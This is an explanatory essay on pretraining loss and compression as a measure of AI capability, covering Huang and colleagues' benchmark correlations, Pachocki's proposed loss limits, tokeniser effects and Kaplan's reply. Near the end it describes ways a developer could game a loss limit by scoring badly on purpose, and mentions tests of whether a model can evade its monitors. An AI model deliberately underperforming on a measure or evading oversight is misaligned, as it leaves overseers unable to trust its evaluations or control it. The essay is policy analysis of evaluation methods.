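In 1999 the computer scientist Matt Mahoney proposed text compression as an alternative to Turing's imitation game. Suppose a machine had the exact probability of every human reply at every point in a conversation. If it chose its replies with those probabilities, no interrogator could tell it from a person. An ideal compressor of human text needs the same probabilities. For example, to compress a recipe well, a program has to assign a high probability to "oven" after "take the cake out of the", which requires some knowledge of baking. Compression also gives a numerical score without any judges.

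In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used people's guesses at the next letter to estimate that English contains between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. The best compression programs of the late 1990s still needed about two, so machines still seemed worse than people at predicting English.

Mahoney's argument is convincing for a perfect predictor, but every real predictor is imperfect. If one imperfect program compresses a text into a smaller file than another does, it may have learned more about spelling and punctuation but less about the things the text describes, such as cakes.

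Marcus Hutter, co-author of the universal intelligence definition, set up a compression prize in 2006. Contestants now compress the first billion bytes of a copy of English Wikipedia, and the size of the program that restores the text counts toward the total, which stops them from hiding Wikipedia inside the program. By 2024 the best entry had reached about 111 million bytes, or 0.89 bits per byte. The size rule also keeps out large language models, since a model with seven billion parameters at two bytes each takes up fourteen times as much space as the text.

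When researchers measure a language model's loss, they leave out the size of the model. Huang and colleagues justify this by noting that the model's size becomes negligible if it compresses enough text. That is true of storage, but the measure then doesn't account for how much the model knew beforehand, which Chollet's definition of intelligence is meant to subtract.

### How closely benchmark scores follow compression

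Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 31 public models, including 12 that specialise in code or mathematics. They collected web pages, computer code and mathematics papers, with at least about 100 million characters of each. They used only text from June to October 2023 to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress the text, and compared this with the model's average score on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K.

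For the 19 general-purpose models, the correlation between bits per character and average score was −0.931. Scores typically lay about three percentage points from the fitted straight line. By field, the correlations were −0.935 for knowledge and common sense, −0.937 for code and −0.953 for mathematics. The models came from nine series by different developers, so the result does not depend on one company's methods.

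However, the line covers a narrow range, from roughly 0.40 to 0.54 bits per character. Huang and colleagues deliberately left out poorly trained models, whose scores are noisy, and today's much stronger models did not yet exist. The line must also flatten eventually, because no benchmark score can exceed 100%. Models with more parameters and more training data usually do better at both prediction and benchmarks, so the correlation does not show that compression produces the abilities.

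The choice of text also matters, because a low loss on one kind of text does not guarantee a low loss on another. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measured how well models predict text from 546 separate domains, and Huang and colleagues matched each kind of text to the benchmarks for that field.

They also tested only base models, before any later training. One reason was a common belief that a model acquires its intelligence in pretraining and changes relatively little afterwards. That belief became much harder to hold later in 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model.

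### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's own models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that modern AI techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large amount of text. If so, progress in compression is the central trend to watch.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model gave to the correct next token, as a geometric average.

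| | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits. In Kaplan's summary of the idea (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026), each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limits would depend not only on loss but also on "other measurements".

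Loss has practical advantages for this purpose. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent research tool and notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A company could therefore know it was approaching a limit before it finished the model. Huang and colleagues add that researchers can easily replace the test text with newer text if they suspect contamination. A limit on computing power would be easier to check. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR who prefers loss because much of the recent progress seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

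### The tokeniser problem

Loss per token depends on the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose model A cuts a 4,000-character text into 1,000 tokens with a loss of 0.90 per token, and model B cuts the same text into 800 tokens with a loss of 1.00 per token.

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,000 | 0.90 | 900 | 0.32 |
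| Model B | 800 | 1.00 | 800 | 0.29 |

B scores worse on the published measure but compresses the text into a file 11% smaller than A's. Its score per token is worse because its tokens are longer, so each one contains more to predict. Only A would have crossed a limit of 0.95 per token.

Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the total by the number of characters. OpenAI's own series may need a similar correction. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve does not allow for the new tokeniser introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer on average, an uncorrected curve would understate the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

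Reporting results in bits per character would give them a common unit, but they still wouldn't be fully comparable if companies tested on different data. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own unpublished code, which other companies can't use. Anthropic also published a curve, but Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic used different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable.

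### A sevenfold acceleration

METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.80 would take five years at the earlier rate and less than nine months at the later one. Cotra and Denain left an unreleased internal model out of the calculation and discuss what additional data would help to interpret the change.

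The faster line covers only about nine months, and there are reasons not to project it forward. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 in similar terms. gw is not certain that this is the explanation but thinks any alternative has to improve on it. If it is right, the average over the whole period is a better basis for projection. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76, the loss fell by about 0.04 a year, nearly twice the slow rate but about a quarter of the fast one.

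The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from the measurement, because recent models train more on code and OpenAI tested them on code. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some indirect evidence against Ord's explanation. Among 19 models with public weights, losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly. But none of these models was OpenAI's newest, so Ord's explanation remains possible.

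Capability indexes and loss have changed at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. Yet Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In 2026 the loss broke its trend, while Epoch AI's index did not.

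According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a research note by METR suggests, as an explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, whereas a benchmark may allow thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer. A model could therefore become much better at predicting each token without improving as much at using a long chain of them. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and it reviews its research notes less thoroughly than its reports.

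### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Kaplan welcomed OpenAI's data but named three drawbacks of loss as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises:

- *It misses reinforcement learning.* In this later stage of training, developers reward a model for good results, such as correct solutions to science problems or working code.
- *Companies can shift the number* through the way they set up training or format the test.
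- *A limit would push development toward reinforcement learning*, which might be more dangerous.

Kaplan supported the first point with models that have nearly the same loss but different scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. oaoage and Faisal give the same figures. The last column adds Epoch AI's own scores as a check on the capability scores.

| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
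|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

On Epoch AI's scale, o3 is about 18 points ahead of GPT-4o, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores are far apart. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year, so reinforcement learning and the other changes added more than a year's progress with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

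If companies had agreed not to go below a compression limit of 0.89, they would have held back GPT-4.5 but released o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's index. The index may miss some of GPT-4.5's strengths, because its benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, where reinforcement learning helps most. But a limit on dangerous progress would need to cover those abilities too.

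Lower loss still goes with higher capability among OpenAI's models that do not reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI scores GPT-3.5 at 119, GPT-4 at 126, GPT-4o at 128 and GPT-4.5 at 137, and their losses fall in the same order. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss can indicate a model's minimum capability but not its maximum. A high loss is therefore poor evidence that a model is weak, even though a low loss is good evidence that it is capable. A safety limit requires evidence that a model is weak, because its purpose is to assure people that the models it permits are not too capable.

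### What the number captures

Loss gives every token the same weight, regardless of how much depends on it. Suppose two developers each improve a model that reads medical notes of 1,000 tokens. The first model gets slightly better at predicting ordinary phrases, which lowers the loss by 0.01 per token, or 10 per note. The second now gives the one word that names the right drug a probability of 90% instead of 10%, which lowers the loss by ln 9, or about 2.2 per note. Measured by loss, the first improvement is more than four times as large, but a doctor would much prefer the second.

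Averaging over a large and varied text reduces this problem, because a model can lower its loss only so far by learning phrases. To lower it further, the model has to predict the results of calculations, the next step of a proof or what a character in a story will do. But nobody has a theory of which ability appears at which loss. Mowshowitz quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on OpenAI's scale.

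Loss also doesn't measure deliberation. When a text reaches "34957 × 70764 =", the model has to predict the next digits immediately. A reasoning model that could work out the product first would be nearly certain of them, but according to overfeed.news, Pachocki said that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce perplexity. Loss therefore measures something like a model's knowledge and quick pattern recognition, and misses much of what people do when they solve an unfamiliar problem.

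Comparing models with people shows even more clearly that loss and intelligence can differ. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* describes a game in which 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token of a text and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 49% of the time. A model with only 125 million parameters did better than every player except one, who had made just 70 guesses. People might beat the small model with practice, and the game counted correct guesses rather than measuring loss. Even so, few people would call that model more intelligent than the players. Writing a sensible sentence and guessing someone else's exact next word are different skills, and although Mahoney's perfect predictor would have both, a real predictor may have only one.

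### What companies would do under a limit

A company that had reached a limit could continue to improve the same pretrained model in other ways. Ivanov estimated how much room this leaves, using the 19 public reasoning models, which date from January 2025 to July 2026. Ivanov fitted the equation

capability = a + b × loss + c × release date

where *c* is the yearly gain among models with the same loss. It came to 6.9 points on Epoch AI's index, compared with 13.3 points for the best public models overall. Capability at a fixed loss therefore rose about 52% as fast as the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval from 35 to 75%.

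Ivanov infers that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. The effect might be smaller, because a company that could no longer gain from pretraining would probably move its researchers and computing power to reinforcement learning. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading companies' private models, but notes that slowing progress by half could still be worthwhile.

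Faisal reports Kaplan's concern that the shift would also lead companies to start with smaller pretrained models and train them harder afterwards, in ways that might be less safe. This is plausible, but Kaplan presents it as a risk, not a measured effect, and oaoage notes that Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial.

A limit would also reward companies for scoring badly, whereas they normally train toward a benchmark to raise their scores. The parents in Binet's Paris who coached a child to seem backward had a similar incentive. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on any text that contains one, because it gives the correct token a probability of zero, but it could otherwise be arbitrarily capable. A less obvious trick would be to spread the probabilities more evenly. If a company lowers the probability of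 a correct token from 80% to 55%, the loss on that token rises from 0.22 to 0.60, but the token is still the model's first choice and its answers may not change.

Kaplan would therefore combine several measures. According to Faisal, these are a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two relate more directly to the danger that concerns both companies, that AI systems will improve their successors faster than people can supervise, but they are harder to define than loss.

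Since Pachocki also wanted other measurements, the two scientists disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. Loss seems most useful as an early warning, because a company that saw it fall sharply during pretraining would know to test the finished model more carefully. A high loss should not exempt a model from those tests. Kaplan also proposes placing independent auditors inside the companies. They could run every company's models on the same secret text and report bits per character, which would remove the tokeniser problem and make the result harder to manipulate.
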